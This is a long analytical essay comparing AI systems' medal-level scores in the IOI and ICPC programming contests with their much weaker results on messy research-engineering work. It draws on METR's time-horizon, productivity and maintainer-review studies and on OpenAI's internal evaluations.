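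With 50 programs for each subtask, this method scored 332.27 points. With 5,000, it scored 446.75, just enough for gold. The higher score comes from a single run, and the team chose gpt-oss-120b because it did best of four open-weight models on these same tasks. Just reaching gold on new tasks would therefore be stronger evidence.

The tournament accounts for much of the score. Choosing at random from the same 5,000 programs gave 300.10 points. Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning, a rule much like the one OpenAI used for o3, gave only 277.36. Favouring the largest groups gave 299.87, no better than choosing at random. A majority vote works well when most attempts are right, but on a hard subtask only a handful of the thousands of programs may be correct, and those in the largest groups may share the same mistake.

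The ranking still missed some good programs. For 35 of the 39 subtasks, the best program was in one of the 50 highest-ranked groups, but the system could not submit 50 programs for every subtask of a task. Its weakest result was 22.09 points on the task "Migrations", where OpenAI's system scored 65 and the best student overall scored 91.23.

The method also uses a lot of compute. Writing 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks, or 195,000 in total, took about 7.3 billion tokens, and the tournament used another 7.3 billion. Samadi and colleagues do not say how many GPUs they used.

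### GenCorrect: learn from each round of submissions

GenCluster uses the judges' scores mainly to decide when to stop working on a subtask. A student would also use them to improve the program. Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Nemotron-Cascade*, giving a 14-billion-parameter model feedback over several rounds. The model scored 90.37 points on "Triple Peaks", against 75.29 for OpenAI's system. That task involves counting triples and also constructing an example, and feedback is especially useful for the second part because the example can be improved repeatedly.

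Ficek and colleagues made feedback the centre of GenCorrect, which they published in September 2026. It has five rounds, each with ten submissions, to stay within the IOI's limit of 50:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs for the whole task, choosing for itself which subtask to work on.
2. The system picks ten programs that differ as much as possible. It starts with one, adds the program least like it, then the one least like either of those, and so on. It then replaces each with the most complete-looking program among those similar to it.
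3. The judging software runs the ten programs and returns their scores on every subtask.
4. The model receives the best scores so far and a few of the most useful earlier programs. It chooses a subtask that still has points to gain and writes the next 200 programs.

NVIDIA tested this method with two models. The smaller has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time, and the larger has 550 billion and uses 55 billion. On the IOI 2025 tasks, the smaller model averaged 360.6 points after one round and 468.2 after five. The original model's single answers averaged 130 points, so the gain was 338. More than half of it came from the repeated attempts and feedback rather than from training.

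The larger model started lower, at 343.9, but finished at 502.0. It was only slightly better than the small model when each gave one answer, so its advantage came mostly from how well it used many attempts and the judges' scores.

GenCorrect also generates far fewer programs than GenCluster. Five rounds of 200 programs for each of six tasks make at most 6,000, compared with GenCluster's 195,000. The two use different models, so the method alone may not explain GenCorrect's higher scores, but using feedback seems to be a much more efficient way to find good programs than generating more of them.

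It helped less on the ICPC problems. The small model went from solving 8.6 problems to 9.4, and the larger one from 9.0 to 9.6, with almost no improvement after the first few rounds. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the gains were smaller because the ICPC's judges only accept or reject a program. A model can work out from a score of 40 out of 100 which subtasks it has solved, but it learns much less from a rejection.

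NVIDIA then prepared the larger model for the 2026 IOI and ran it during the contest, before the tasks became public. The team retrained it on solutions by GLM-5.2, a better teacher. To speed it up, they stored its parameters at lower precision and had it predict several tokens at a time. Together these changes lowered its score for a single answer on the 2025 tasks from 59.4% to 52.8%, but let each GPU produce text 3.7 times as fast. This was a good trade because the method depends on many attempts. In the last round the model wrote 1,000 programs instead of 200, and the system chose ten by running them on test inputs, much as GenCluster does.

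In this unsupervised run the system scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best student scored 498.27. It was the first time an AI system had outscored every human contestant on a set of IOI tasks. NVIDIA later ran the standard version of GenCorrect five times on the same tasks, and it averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The special preparations may therefore have added little, and an unlucky run could have finished just behind the best student. The margin also depends on the year. In 2025 the top student scored 591.23, well above the 502.0 that the earlier version of the larger model averaged on that year's tasks.

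Training on worked solutions took fewer GPUs than the live run, which used up to 760. NVIDIA trained the small model on 64 of its GB300 GPUs and the larger one on 128.

The table shows how the published systems compare. All of these scores are for at most 50 submissions per task.

| System | IOI tasks | Programs written | Score | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 2024, live | 10,000 per subtask | 213 | About 360 |
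| o3 | 2024, after the contest | 1,024 per task | 395.64 | About 360 |
| GenCluster with gpt-oss-120b | 2025, after the contest | 5,000 per subtask | 446.75 | 438.30 |
| GenCorrect, small model | 2025, after the contest | Up to 1,000 per task | 468.2 | 438.30 |
| GenCorrect, larger model | 2025, after the contest | Up to 1,000 per task | 502.0 | 438.30 |
| GenCorrect, larger model, retrained | 2026, live | Up to 1,800 per task | 535.4 | 361.12 |

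### A cheap, exact check

All of these methods need a way to check each attempt, and the check has to be fast because they run it so often. By the 39th step of reinforcement learning, Ficek and colleagues' small model had written about 40,000 programs, and their software had to compile and test every one. They began with 4,000 problems that had reliable tests, but left out 781 of them, almost a fifth. Those problems were fine for human contestants, but their tests consistently took more than five minutes to run, which was too slow for training.

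The check also has to be exact. Li and colleagues on the AlphaCode team found that in earlier collections of contest problems, between 30% and 60% of the programs that passed all the tests were wrong, because the tests were too few or too easy. Training on such tests would reward many incorrect programs and teach the model to write more of them. The team reduced the figure to 4% by generating more tests.

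The systems can make up for some missing checks with their own tests, slow reference programs or a model acting as judge. These are less reliable than the official tests, which is why o1-ioi scored much better when it could submit everything. Even a model that writes its own tests needs an exact statement of what counts as a correct answer. The IOI and ICPC organisers had written both that statement and the hidden tests before the contests began.

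## How does research engineering differ from a contest problem?

A contestant starts with a complete statement of the problem, and the judges have the tests ready. A research engineer often has to work out what the problem is and how to tell whether it has been solved. Following one job of each kind from start to finish shows the effects of this difference. The contest job is "Stacking Cups", a problem from the 2025 ICPC finals about building a tower exactly h cm high. The engineering job, which is invented but ordinary, is to deal with a large training run whose loss jumps after six days and does not come back down.

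### A contest problem from start to finish

A contestant might begin by drawing a few small towers. When each cup stands on the rim of a smaller one, the heights add up, so cups of 1, 3 and 7 cm make a tower of 11 cm. The unused cups can go inside the tallest one, where they add no height. The program therefore needs to find a set of cups that includes the tallest and whose heights add up to h.

This idea fails on the first sample, which requires a height of 9 cm from four cups. The tallest cup takes up 7 cm, and no set of different odd numbers adds up to the remaining 2. But a tower built inside the tallest cup can stick out at the top, as the sample answer shows. The same trick works for any larger number of cups, so the contestant adds it to the program as a special case.

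To look for other exceptions, the contestant can write a slow program that tries every order of up to eight cups. With three or more cups, it finds exactly one height between the lowest and the highest that no order produces, always 2 cm below the highest. The fast program should print "impossible" for that height.

A contestant's job ends when the judges accept the program, which the quickest team achieved after 35 minutes. Nobody will have to read the program, extend it or run it again next year.

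### A failed training run from start to finish

Suppose a company is training a language model on 2,000 GPUs at an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, which comes to $96,000 a day, and the training loss jumps on the sixth night.

The engineer first has to decide what to aim for. The company wants a good model, soon and within a budget, but nobody has written down how it would trade quality, time and money against each other. Restarting from the last saved copy and training in smaller steps might get past the trouble by morning, but it could leave the finished model slightly worse. Looking for the cause could take days, during which the GPUs sit idle or train a model the company may throw away.

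The loss graph shows when the run failed but not why. The engineer sees in the logs that the changes to the model's parameters began to grow about four hours before the jump. Colleagues add information that isn't in the code. One remembers that the team switched to a new data source on the fourth day, and another says that a faulty machine caused a similar jump in the previous model.

The engineer suspects the data, restarts from a copy of the model saved before the loss jumped, and skips the batches that came just before the jump. The loss falls normally for ten hours and then jumps again. That attempt cost $40,000. Meanwhile the engineer has trained a small version of the model on the same data without trouble, so either the data are fine or the fault appears only at full size.

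Next the engineer records more measurements inside the large model and finds that the values in one layer grow until they exceed the range the chip can store. After the engineer changes that layer, the run continues past the point where it had failed.

Unlike a contestant, the engineer doesn't get a verdict on whether the change worked. The training run has three weeks left and may fail again. Even if it doesn't, the change may have made the model a little worse, and the company has no undamaged run to compare it with. The engineer also has to explain the change to colleagues, because they will build the next model with the same code.

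### Feedback, context and order

Contest judges give an exact verdict on a program within minutes. The engineer waited ten hours to learn that one fix had failed and may wait weeks to learn whether the other was a good one. AI agents have had trouble with this kind of work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested models for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Without an easy check such as a set of tests, the models often failed to determine whether their answers were right. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden function when information about it was hard to get.

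Prior knowledge also matters more to the engineer. The problem statement for "Stacking Cups" contains everything specific to that problem, while the engineer relied on what colleagues remembered. Kwa and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps by giving several real jobs from one of METR's own code repositories to skilled contractors who had never seen the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff; one fix, for example, took staff 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

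The contractors' times, rather than the staff's, predicted how well the AI models in that test (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) did. The staff's easiest job, adding simple comments to ten files, took them less than five minutes, but no model did it correctly in about 30 attempts. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code. The test covered only a handful of jobs and the models are now old, but the results suggest that even extensive general programming knowledge is a poor substitute for knowing a particular project.

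Another difference is whether later steps depend on earlier ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could divide them up and finish in an hour. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that only someone who knows what has already been tried can understand.

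By that standard, an ICPC final is twelve fairly short tasks rather than one long one, and an AI system can work on all of them at once. The engineer could not divide the work on the failed run this way, because the idea of measuring inside the large model came from the second jump and the small model's success, and neither had happened by the first morning.

Dependent steps also let mistakes build up. If a job has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of going right, and nobody catches the errors, the job succeeds only 36% of the time. A contestant with the same 95% chance on each of twelve separate problems would expect to solve more than eleven. Engineers catch many of their errors, so 36% is too pessimistic, but catching them takes feedback that a training run is slow to provide.

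### What an attempt costs

The engineer's first attempt was expensive because it used all 2,000 GPUs. A much cheaper attempt might need 500 GPU-hours, or about eight hours on 64 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost $1,000, and 200 such attempts would cost $200,000. Running them one after another on the same 64 GPUs would take about 65 days, and running them all at once would require 12,800 GPUs. These figures are illustrative, and a company can easily spend more.

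Checking 200 contest programs costs almost nothing. If a problem has 50 hidden tests with a two-second limit on each, a server with 64 processor cores would finish in a little over five minutes, even if every program used all its time on every test. Writing the programs costs more. NVIDIA's GenCluster used about 37,400 tokens per program, so 200 programs come to about 7.5 million tokens, or about $7.50 at an illustrative price of $1 per million.

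The contest systems depended on this low price. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries, which cost about $7.50 in total. For the training run, the same chance costs $200,000, and someone still has to recognize the successful attempt.

Engineers reduce the cost by trying ideas on small models first. At 5 GPU-hours each, 200 attempts cost only $2,000. This works when the small model behaves like the large one. In the example, the small model did not, so engineers would have learned nothing about the failure from those 200 attempts.

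Expensive mistakes also raise the standard for handing work to an AI system. One of the main time-horizon researchers wrote for METR in January 2026 that when reliability is critical and people can't easily check the result, some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. By contrast, a contest system can win gold even if it succeeds only 1% of the time.

### Messiness

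METR uses "messiness" to mean the features of real work that benchmark tasks usually lack. Kwa and colleagues defined 16 such features and gave each task one point for every feature it had. The table puts their definitions in plain words and applies them to the two examples. The ratings in the last two columns are rough and not METR's, and a few are debatable. For instance, a rejected program at the ICPC does some lasting harm because of the time penalty.

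| Factor | Meaning | "Stacking Cups" | Failed training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-life source | The task represents a whole real job that nobody has simplified | No | Yes |
| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something that runs out | No | Yes |
| Hard to reset | It is difficult to return to the starting point | No | No |
| Irreversible mistakes | An early mistake can easily make the final result worse for good | No | Yes |
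| Changing environment | The situation changes even if the worker does nothing | No | Yes |
| Unclear causes | The worker can't easily tell which effects came from their own actions | No | Yes |
| No fully automatic scoring | People have to judge part of the result | No | Yes |
| Unstated purpose | A result can meet every stated condition and still be useless | No | Yes |
| Unclear scoring | The worker doesn't know exactly how others will weigh the result | No | Yes |
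| Opponents | Others will exploit any weakness | No | No |
| No check provided | The worker has to find their own way to check the answer | No | Yes |
| Real-time coordination | The worker has to coordinate with others or manage several processes at once | No | Yes |
| Self-modification | An agent has to change part of itself or make itself a new tool | No | No |
| Self-improvement | An agent has to become permanently better at a wide range of tasks | No | No |
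| Information seeking | The worker has to find out things that nobody could know in advance | No | Yes |
| Novel situation | Much of the difficulty comes from an unusual feature | Yes | No |

On this count, the contest problem scores 1 and the training run scores 11. METR's test tasks averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the paper.

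Each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. If the same rule held for a research paper, its messiness alone would lower the success rate by 47 to 96 points compared with an average METR task of the same length. That range is too wide to be much use, and the estimate applies the rule to scores that Kwa and colleagues never tested. Messiness also accounted for only about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained.

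The list may also exaggerate the effect of messiness on later models, because the researchers chose features that they expected to cause trouble for the models of the time. They found that a mess can affect people and models in opposite ways. In one task, the worker had to find a fact in a folder of research papers. When the researchers gave the files meaningless names and removed a hint about which report to look in, people took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The hint had contained a slightly wrong abbreviation, and o1 often searched for that exact abbreviation, found nothing and guessed. Without the hint, it searched more widely.

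Models did worse on messier tasks, but their rate of improvement may matter more than that gap. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the cleaner ones. No task scored above 8 for messiness, so these results don't show whether models improved as quickly on jobs as messy as the training run.

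### Faster on benchmarks, slower at work

If these differences were unimportant, a model that does well on programming tests should also make programmers faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomized trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, averaging two hours each. For almost every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

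The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. Developers said that the AI tools lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the tools' suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the output. They also expected too much of AI, so they presumably used it when it did not help. Research engineers who know their own code well are in a similar position, though the result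 might not apply to someone starting a new project.

METR then had an AI agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 such tasks on its own, and reported the results in its August 2025 *Research Update*. The tasks came from two of the projects in the trial. One was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points).

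METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's patches, or proposed changes to the code, and decided that none was ready to merge into the project. Four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three broke the project's rules on formatting and similar matters. One of the four had passed even though its main function was wrong.

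The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the time a developer took to do the whole task. So the agent had done useful work, but passing the tests did not mean the patch was finished. The sample was tiny, and METR's staff made the judgement rather than the projects' maintainers.

METR (2026) addressed both weaknesses in a larger study published in March. It used SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark that has 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects and grades each patch by running automated tests. Four maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the problems without knowing who or what had written them. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

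Maintainers can disagree about whether to accept good code, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated that rate as a score of 100%, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this correction, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

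Some patches were rejected for style, but others broke other code or failed to solve the problem. GPT-5 did substantially worse than the Anthropic models on code quality, though it had supplied most of OpenAI's accepted programs at the ICPC finals, where code quality isn't judged.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise the patch, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The study was lenient in one respect, since the maintainers ignored missing tests. OpenAI points out that automatic tests can also be too strict, because tests written for one particular change can reject other valid solutions. METR found little of this. When maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only one of 27 problems.

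### Have newer models closed the gap?

By the time of the March study, the evidence on developers' speed had already changed. METR had begun a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Many used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little help. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but did not break the results down by model. Both results are compatible with no effect. For the original developers, the range runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

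The real gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing from the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models seem to speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

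Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount. In July, METR (2026) estimated how an eightfold rise in the code output of Anthropic's contributors affects researchers. In the simplest version of the calculation, research speeds up by a factor of 8^β, where β is the weight of coding in the work as a whole. If coding counts for half, to take an illustrative figure, research goes about 2.8 times as fast. The other half includes decisions like the engineer's choice between restarting quickly and looking for the cause.

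OpenAI's researchers knew about this difference when they entered the 2025 contests. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Sheryl Hsu, who announced the company's IOI result, said that reasoning models had been very good at tasks with answers that are easy to check. The interview was about the mathematical olympiad, but OpenAI used the same model in its IOI entry. In the work people want help with, an answer can be mostly right with a few errors, or correct but badly presented, and Hsu expected future tasks to be "more loosely specified and harder overall".

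Hsu saw the olympiad as a step in that direction, because a written proof is harder to grade than a number. To prepare for it, the team had worked on grading answers with no single correct form. Hsu said that this work was not part of GPT-5 but that OpenAI hoped to use it in later models. If such methods work, developers could train models on qualities like clear documentation, and the gap METR found would be temporary.

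One test of this is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Its tasks are real problems from open-source projects. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says the benchmark grades patches using hidden tests and requirements written by the projects' maintainers, including whether a patch follows the project's conventions. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 maintainers helped build the first version and that each task took 40 hours of work. A patch that fails any requirement a maintainer would insist on gets no points.

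Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and relies more on informal instructions. Cognition contrasts these tasks with one from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent has to write a faster version of part of a software library. That task is close to a contest problem, because its instructions list the kinds of input that the hidden tests will cover and require a program at least 5,000 times as fast as the original. In FrontierCode 2.0, the instructions may mention a bug in one place that also exists in another, and a good agent should find and fix both.

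All eight models in Cognition's comparison scored lower on version 2.0 than on version 1.1, some by much more than others. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Version 2.0 also has stricter marking, so the informal instructions may explain only part of the drop. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. These scores include partial credit for meeting the less important requirements, so 49.1% doesn't mean maintainers would merge that share of the patches.

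Progress has been faster on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. They gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the freelancer's. People judge the results, so an agent can't succeed just by passing tests. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

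An increase of that size in 13 months is strong evidence that AI can also improve at work that a program can't mark. But a freelance project comes with a client's brief, and a FrontierCode task comes with a working repository and a description of what to change. Neither benchmark has tasks in which an agent must spend $40,000 to learn that its first idea was wrong.

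## How did the medal-winning models do on tests of research engineering?

GPT-5 allows the most direct comparison because it supplied eleven of OpenAI's twelve accepted programs at the ICPC finals and was public, so outside researchers could test it. On METR's software and machine-learning tasks, it succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 2 hours 17 minutes. The same results imply a success rate of about 25% on tasks that take a full working day. OpenAI also has a test built from problems that had delayed its own research, and even models newer than GPT-5 solved very few of them.

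The comparison favours the contest result because GPT-5 had several attempts at each ICPC problem and another model chose among them, while METR and OpenAI mostly measure how often a single attempt succeeds.

### The 50% time horizon

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model runs. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

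To find the lengths, METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, using this formula for the probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, the slope averages roughly 0.6 on its software tasks. With that slope, doubling the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

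GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes. A 10-minute task is 3.78 doublings shorter, and 0.6 × 3.78 is 2.27, so the odds of success are e^2.27, or about 9.6 to 1, which is a 91% chance. An 8-hour task is 1.81 doublings longer, so the odds are about 3 to 1 against, or a 25% chance. The table gives the chances of success for other task lengths.

| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
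| 10 minutes | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 79% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 38% |
| 8 hours | 25% |
| 40 hours | 8% |

These figures are imprecise. OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's horizon as 65 to 270 minutes. Across that range, the estimated chance of success on an 8-hour task varies from 15% to 38%. The last row is an extrapolation, because the longest tasks in METR's original set took people about 16 hours.

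The horizon also shrinks quickly if an employer needs better than even odds of success. With the same slope, GPT-5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 28 minutes, but 98% of the time only on tasks of a minute and a half. METR does not publish horizons for reliability as high as 99% because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Making repeated attempts and choosing perfectly among them would therefore raise its success rate from about half to about two thirds. Any further gain would require solving tasks it had failed every time. This limits how much the contest systems' method could help on such tasks, even where attempts cost little to run.

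### How long is a contest problem?

The ICPC problems may have been shorter than two-hour tasks, which would help explain why GPT-5 solved eleven of the twelve problems but only half of all two-hour tasks. The winning team from St. Petersburg solved 11 problems in 15 person-hours, or about 82 minutes of one student's time per problem. With one attempt at each, GPT-5 should succeed on 61% of METR tasks of that length, or about seven out of twelve. Several attempts and a good way of choosing among them could plausibly raise that to eleven.

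This calculation depends on whose solving time is used. The St. Petersburg students were the best in the world at this kind of problem, while METR's professionals are skilled but not champions. If such a professional needed eight hours for a typical finals problem, GPT-5 would be expected to solve only three of the twelve on the first attempt, and solving eleven would suggest it was much better at contests than at other software tasks. Many professionals would never solve the harder problems.

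METR compared the two kinds of work more systematically in July 2025, shortly before the contests. It estimated time horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks, using the same kind of curve. For contest programming it used LiveCodeBench, which scores easy, medium and hard contest problems separately. Where METR knew how often people succeeded at a task, it increased the task's length to account for failures. For example, people succeeded 72% of the time on a test of using a computer through its screen, so METR divided their times by 0.72. This rule can't give a finite length for Problem C of the ICPC finals, because no student team solved it.

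The best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on the programming contest problems, METR's own software tasks, mathematics contests and science questions. These horizons were doubling every two to six months.

This is evidence against a large gap between contests and engineering. The method can detect large gaps, as it did on tests of computer use, where horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or about two years behind at the rate of progress then. The estimates for contests and software are rough enough that one horizon could be four times the other. But if horizons double every four months, a factor of four is a lead of only eight months. This suggests that within a year of a model winning a programming contest, models will be able to handle software tasks of similar length.

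The two horizons are not fully comparable, though, because the slope for contest problems was much steeper than the 0.6 for software tasks. If it were 1.2, for example, a model with a horizon of 137 minutes would solve 99% of 10-minute contest problems but only 10% of 8-hour ones, compared with 91% and 25% for software tasks. METR's researchers suspect that hard contest problems differ from easy ones in more than length. A hard problem may depend on a single idea that a contestant either has or doesn't.

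A more serious objection is that a program marks both kinds of task. METR chose tasks that, like contest problems, are self-contained and have clear, automatic tests of success. Its researchers expect every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field, because models can easily be improved through reinforcement learning on tasks that take little effort to run and score. They don't know how large the difference is, or whether it shrinks over time. They add that people may create benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect progress soon. Similar horizons may therefore show that models are equally good at two kinds of work with exact checks, without showing how good they are at engineering that lacks such checks.

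### More time on the same task

METR published RE-Bench in November 2024 and later included it in its time-horizon tasks. Time horizons compare tasks of different lengths, while RE-Bench varies how long people and models may spend on the same task. It has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research. One is to make a GPU kernel faster. Another is to predict from small experiments how best to set up a larger training run. A third is to build a system that gets an older language model to solve programming-contest problems in Rust.

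A program scores the work on each task, but no task has a perfect answer, so a worker can keep improving the result. METR compared 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts with attempts by AI agents that used models of the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. The agents could divide their time among several attempts and keep the best.

With two hours for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts for both people and agents, the experts scored about twice as high. The agents could write and test ideas more than ten times as fast as a person, which probably helped them find the easier improvements early, but people made better use of the extra time.

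An agent that is ahead after two hours and behind after thirty-two would look very strong in a five-hour contest. But the result is from 2024 and does not directly measure how long GPT-5 or its successors could keep improving. The tasks are also more like contests than much of research engineering is, because the worker can check the score along the way and knows that higher is better.

### Tests from inside OpenAI

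OpenAI tests its models partly on work from its own laboratory and publishes the results in system cards, which describe what a model can do and what risks it may pose. The tests help show whether a model has reached "High" capability in AI self-improvement, which OpenAI defines as equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had improved modestly on all of these tests but had not reached that level. GPT-5, an older model that did worse on the tests, was therefore also below that level when it helped to win the ICPC.

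The easiest of OpenAI's tests used questions from its interviews for research engineers. Reasoning models released before GPT-5 scored very high on them. OpenAI warned that the questions take about an hour, while real machine-learning research takes a month to more than a year, so a model that does well in the interview might be unable to do the job. The same warning applies to contest problems, which are about as short.

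OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes a test called OpenAI PRs, which uses real changes that employees made to the company's code. A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to add a change to a shared code base. The agent receives the code as it was before the change and a human-written description of what to do. It edits the files with command-line tools, and hidden tests, also written by people, then determine whether it has succeeded.

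The codebase is much larger than a contest program, and the agent has to fit its change into it. But someone else has decided what to change and how to test it, so the task leaves out much of an engineer's job. The tests also don't measure whether a colleague would accept the code, and METR's study with maintainers suggests that many changes that pass would need more work.

MLE-bench tests whether an agent can build machine-learning models. It consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. The competitions offered a total of $1.9 million in prizes. In one, the task is to identify chemicals from rotated images of their molecules. OpenAI used 30 of the more manageable competitions. The agent gets the data, the instructions, a GPU and usually 24 hours, and it succeeds if its predictions would have earned at least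 a bronze medal.

This is real engineering, because the agent has to prepare data, train models and decide which experiments are worth the time. But it is still a contest, with a fixed goal and a numerical score on hidden data. An attempt is also fairly cheap. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, 24 hours on one GPU costs $48.

PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. The full version has 20 papers selected for special presentation at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024. The agent must understand what each paper contributed, write the code from scratch and run the experiments successfully. Each attempt is graded against a rubric, and the 20 rubrics contain 8,316 detailed requirements, or about 416 per paper. OpenAI used ten of the papers and gave its models one attempt at each, without web access.

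The rubrics give partial credit, as IOI subtasks do, so an agent can earn points for correct pieces of code even if its experiments never reproduce the paper's result. An engineer who needs to know whether a method works may care only about that result. The agent also knows that the paper's method is supposed to work, while an engineer trying a new idea doesn't know whether it will.

Progress on these tests was uneven after the contests. In December 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex did better than GPT-5 on MLE-bench but worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was a month old. On PaperBench it did better than any earlier OpenAI model. On the pull-request test it scored the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking, the general model it was based on. If a single skill explained the results on all three tests, the scores would have moved together more closely.

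### Problems that took OpenAI more than a day

OpenAI-Proof Q&A is the closest of these tests to the example of the failed training run. Its 20 questions come from problems in OpenAI's own research, such as strange measurements during training, unexpected drops in performance and subtle bugs. Each problem delayed a major project by at least a day, and some affected the results of large training runs. The model gets the code and the files that the original runs produced, and has one attempt to find and explain the cause.

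GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made what OpenAI called meaningful gains over GPT-5 on this test, but GPT-5's score was low. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI compared that model with two others, all three newer than GPT-5. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest average score, 5.8%.

The score was low partly because the test was flawed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that some of the problems turned out to be unsolvable under the test's conditions, so OpenAI stopped using the test, but it did not say how many. Even if half of them were unsolvable, a score of 5.8% would amount to less than 12% on the rest, so the models were probably weak at this kind of diagnosis, though the published score isn't enough to work out how weak.

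The replacement tests debugging, using 41 bugs from experiments at OpenAI that took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. It also includes six tasks in which the model being tested has to rediscover a model's bad behaviour, or a faulty training environment, without being told what to look for. GPT-5.5's median score was 50.5%, not significantly better than the previous model's.

One model scored at most 5.8% on one set of OpenAI's research problems and about 50% on another. The first set contained only problems that had taken a team more than a day, some of which had no findable answer. The second also included bugs that one researcher had fixed in hours. Claims that AI can or cannot debug research therefore mean little unless they describe the bugs.

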